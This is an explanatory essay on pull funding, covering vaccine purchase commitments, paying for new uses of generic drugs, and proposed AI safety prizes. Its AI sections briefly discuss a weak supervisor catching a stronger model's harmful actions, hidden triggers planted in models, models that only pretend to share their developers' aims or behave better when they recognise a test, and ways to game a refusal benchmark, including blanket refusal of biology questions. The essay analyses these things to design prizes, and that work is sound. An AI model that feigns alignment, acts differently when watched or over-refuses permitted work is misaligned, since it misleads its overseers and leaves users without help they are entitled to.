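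Kremer and colleagues accept that the vaccines were close to completion, but reply that in such cases the difficulty is getting companies to build enough capacity, and that the commitment got them to build it. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over much the same period, but without an advance commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, about 67 million fewer children would have received it.

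This is reasonable evidence, but it rests on a comparison between two vaccines that differ in other ways. According to the final evaluation for Gavi, demand might have been high anyway because pneumococcus kills so many children. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, concede that nobody can know what would have happened without it. They add that the vaccine is such good value, at a cost of $83 for each year of healthy life saved, that the commitment would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding things up.

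They make a similar argument about the price, which Médecins Sans Frontières thinks was too high. A donor wastes some money if it offers too much but may get no vaccine if it offers too little. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse. They also admit that at least one company would probably have accepted less.

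The case for purchase commitments is much stronger for spreading an existing product than for inventing a new one. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best terms depend heavily on how far along the product is. The funder should pay for production capacity when a vaccine is nearly ready, and may want several suppliers. But if the vaccine hasn't been invented yet, saving part of the money for later suppliers weakens the incentive to be first.

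Politics also favours products that are nearly ready. A company with a vaccine in late trials will lobby for a purchase commitment that suits it, and a politician may want results before leaving office.

### Paying for new uses of generic drugs

*From Concept to Policy* (Boyer, Chethik and Williams, 2025) proposes pull funding for trials of old drugs for new uses, which companies otherwise have no reason to run. A company would pay for the trial and apply to the FDA for approval of the new use. A public health insurer would then pay the company for each patient who took the drug for that use, no matter who made the pills. The price of the drug could stay low because the reward would not come from sales.

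Their main example is hypothetical. A company spends five years testing metformin against multiple sclerosis and finds that it cuts the risk of a relapse by about half. The FDA approves the new use, and 45,000 patients take the drug in the first year. All of them are covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Each patient needs less hospital and specialist care, which saves Medicare $3,500 a year, and the company gets 70 per cent of the saving:

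45,000 × $3,500 × 0.7 ≈ $110 million a year

Over ten years, Medicare would save about $1.6 billion, pay the company $1.1 billion and keep the remaining $500 million.

A drug can be worth having even if it saves no money, so Boyer and colleagues also offer a formula based on health gains. If the drug gives each patient the equivalent of 0.24 extra years of healthy life annually and Medicare pays $10,000 per year of healthy life, the company again gets about $110 million a year.

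They estimate that companies would become interested if the payments came to about $1 billion. If that sum were paid in ten yearly instalments of $100 million, starting in six years' time, it would be worth about $350 million today to a company that discounts future income at 11 per cent a year. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the company could expect about $105 million, just enough to justify a $100 million trial.

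Under the plan, Medicare would need only a good estimate of how many patients took the drug for the new disease, whereas a patent on a new use depends on catching infringers. Data firms may be able to work out that estimate from insurance claims. An earlier version of the plan, Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Generic Drug Repurposing for Common Diseases* (2024), names IQVIA as one such firm. Boyer and colleagues still list tracking this use as a question that needs more work.

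Paying for uptake also gives the company a reason to apply for approval and tell doctors about the drug, which academics rarely do after a successful trial. Boyer and colleagues cite research finding that FDA approval raised the use of a drug by about 40 per cent. But the company would bear the risk that few doctors prescribed the drug. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Pull Funding at the National Institutes of Health* reports that only about 2 per cent of eligible patients take metformin for prediabetes. The example assumes that 20 per cent of Medicare's multiple sclerosis patients would take the drug. At 2 per cent, the company would collect $11 million a year and lose most of its investment.

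The plan may also be an expensive way to pay for trials. A government that could borrow at 3 per cent would value the same ten payments at about $740 million today. If it instead used grants to fund $100 million trials, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, until one worked, it would spend $333 million on average. Pull funding would be worth the difference only if companies chose much better drugs than a grant committee would, or got them to many more patients.

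Companies may well choose better than grant committees in some cases, since they hold unpublished trial data that the committees can't see. A grant looks like better value where the evidence is public, as with metformin and cancer.

No health insurer appears to have adopted the plan. Boyer and colleagues would prefer the agency that runs Medicare to try it, but say it is unclear whether the agency can legally pay drug developers directly. The Department of Veterans Affairs can pay them directly, but it covers only 9 million people. In April 2026 Chethik was still proposing a pilot, now at the National Institutes of Health. That pilot might need a new law.

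In May, the FDA's *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026) invited comments on finding new uses for old drugs but offered no money, and Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, urged the government to consider push or pull incentives. In August, *Repurposing Generic Drugs*, the Chicago-based Market Shaping Accelerator's page on the project, listed policy papers and a reply to the FDA but no funder.

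### Proposals for AI safety prizes

Delaney's *AI safety prizes* considers which AI problems would suit pull funding. Delaney also worked on the 2024 forecast of the research that companies would neglect. The table lists four of the possible targets, with a rough judgement of how easily a funder could recognise success.

| Target | What would win | How easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how computing power is used | A working device that meets set limits on cost and quality | Fairly easy |
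| Controlling an untrusted model | A weak AI supervisor that catches enough of a stronger model's harmful actions, within a computing budget | Possible, but easy to game |
| Understanding a model's workings | For example, finding a hidden trigger that the organisers have planted | Easy, but narrow |
| Solving alignment | Agreement among a varied panel of researchers that the problem is solved | Very hard |

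Delaney thinks computing hardware is the most promising target. The AI Futures Project has suggested fitting data centres with devices that let their chips run finished AI models but not train new ones. Countries that had agreed to limit training could then check that others were complying. A funder could specify the highest acceptable price, how much the device may slow permitted work, and how long it must withstand a team of paid attackers. The funder could offer a prize for a prototype or promise to buy a certain number of devices.

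Data centre owners have little reason to buy a device that restricts what their chips can do, so the device has few natural customers, although its inventor could patent it. A purchase commitment suits it well because donors would be buying a physical product and could count the units they receive.

Nobody can yet write a similar specification for solving alignment. A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims may give the same answers on every test as one that does share them, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. In 2022, Rethink Priorities looked into the idea of a very large alignment prize and concluded that the main obstacle was finding a question whose answer people would recognise. Its researcher had spent only about 16 hours on the subject, but Delaney has since reached much the same view.

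Delaney therefore suggests more modest rewards, such as prizes for the best safety papers at major conferences. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger in an open-weight model. The organisers could easily check answers because they had planted the trigger themselves, but there is no list of a real model's faults to check answers against.

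Other supporters of pull funding have bigger plans. One is to have experts put prices on many different results and let investors back the teams that try to achieve them. The prices could run to $1.2 billion for an automatic way of tracing how a model arrives at its answers. Another is to subsidise safety tools and independent audits by adding to what AI developers pay for them. A further proposal would offer bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller tasks, including repeating a published experiment to check its main claim. Replication suits small prizes because it is cheap, useful and poorly rewarded. The organisers would have to pay the same whether or not the claim held up, so that contestants had no financial reason to favour either result.

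A reader of Delaney's post suggested paying for good work years after it was done. Each year for ten years, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in a given earlier year. Ten successive juries would judge each year's work, at a total cost of $1 billion. Hindsight would help juries distinguish useful research from research that only looked impressive, but few researchers could afford to wait a decade for an uncertain reward.

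Delaney argues that late payment suits prize funders who are wealthy AI investors, because their money may more than double before a prize falls due. Another reader replied that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the contestants do. If both can double their money in a year, a contestant will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today. Most academics can't invest like this, so they may lose less by waiting, but they are also the least able to pay for the research in the meantime. Delaney suggests giving them grants as well.

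Prizes can also discourage sharing, since a team that publishes an early result may help a rival win. This is a serious drawback for techniques that are valuable because everyone can use them. A funder could offer smaller prizes to teams that publish partial results and useful failures, and could require the winner of the main prize to let anyone use its method freely.

### Passing a safety test without making the model safer

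Suppose a funder offers $100 million for a training method that makes an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. The rules list 1,000 such requests, and the model initially helps with 40 per cent of them. To win, a team must reduce this to 1 per cent without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than one point.

A team could train the model to refuse those 1,000 requests and nothing else. This would meet the rules, but an attacker could still get help by rewording a request. Or the team could make the model refuse every question about biology. If few of the general knowledge questions were about biology, the score would hardly change, but the model would be useless to a medical student. A team that keeps whatever changes improve its score may end up with a method like this without noticing or intending to cheat.

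The organisers could test the models on requests that contestants had never seen. This would defeat simple memorisation, but a team that could enter many times might still win by luck. Suppose a method leaves the model helping with 2 per cent of dangerous requests, twice the 1 per cent limit. It has about a 24 per cent chance of passing a hidden test of 200 requests. If the team enters ten slightly different versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 93 per cent. With 2,000 requests and a single attempt, the method would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing.

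A larger hidden test still measures only what its organisers thought to include. If every request is a single message in English, the test won't show what happens when an attacker uses another language, spreads the request over several messages or retrains the model. Circuit breaking, for example, could have done well on a hidden set of questions even though simple retraining undoes it. A capable model might also recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual.

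The funder could pay half the prize when a method passes and the rest a year later if nobody has broken it, with a separate reward for anyone who does. This would make it riskier to enter a weak method, but winners would wait longer for the full prize, so it would have to be larger.

Expert judges can catch some tricks that a fixed test misses. They would see that a model refusing all biology questions was not what the funder wanted, and they could ask whether a method was likely to work on other models. But they can't detect a flaw that nobody knows about. Delaney also warns that contestants may learn to please the judges instead of doing the best work. In a field as small as AI safety, many judges would also know the contestants.

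Giving judges more freedom makes a prize harder to game, but contestants trust it less. The XPRIZE Foundation reportedly withheld one contest's grand prize after several teams met the written criteria but failed the judges' subjective assessment. If contestants in the earlier example thought there was a 50% chance that judges would reject a valid solution, the prize would have to rise from $100 million to $200 million to attract them. So a funder should probably use prizes for narrow problems with clear tests and give grants for the rest.

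### Who would be the buyer?

Medicare has a reason to pay for a new use of metformin because it would otherwise pay to treat patients' relapses. No institution has a similar budget for AI disasters that might never happen, and the savings from preventing one would go to the public.

Charities could fund some prizes. A prize of $100 million would be about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Employees of AI companies could also contribute, and Delaney thinks independent judges would ease contestants' worries about taking employees' money. The funder should put the money in a separate account when it announces the prize, so that winners would still be paid if the funder later ran short of money. AI developers could fund a prize jointly, though each would prefer that the others paid.

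Governments could create demand for safety through their own purchases. For example, a government might buy AI services only from developers that filter weapons-related material out of their training data. If filtering cost a developer $50 million a year in lost sales, a government contract worth much more than that could persuade it to filter. But the condition would have to cover all the developer's models. Otherwise the developer could supply a filtered model to the government and keep selling an unfiltered one to everyone else, including the people most likely to use it to build a weapon.

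A government can promote a safeguard through its purchases only if it wants the safeguard and will refuse to buy models without it. A department in a hurry may prefer the most capable model, and a military buyer may object to a developer's restrictions, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic's. A government that buys little will also have little influence over how a developer trains its main models.

A funder could instead reward uptake directly, as in the plan for generic drugs. It might pay the inventor of a filtering method $10 million for each of ten leading developers that used it. The inventor would have a reason both to publish the method and to help developers adopt it. But auditors would need access to the developers' training records to confirm that they had used it.

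The developers would still bear the cost of safety. If each of the ten lost $50 million a year in sales, compensating them fully would cost $500 million a year, far more than the inventor's reward. A law that applied to all ten would cost much less because it would prevent most of those losses.
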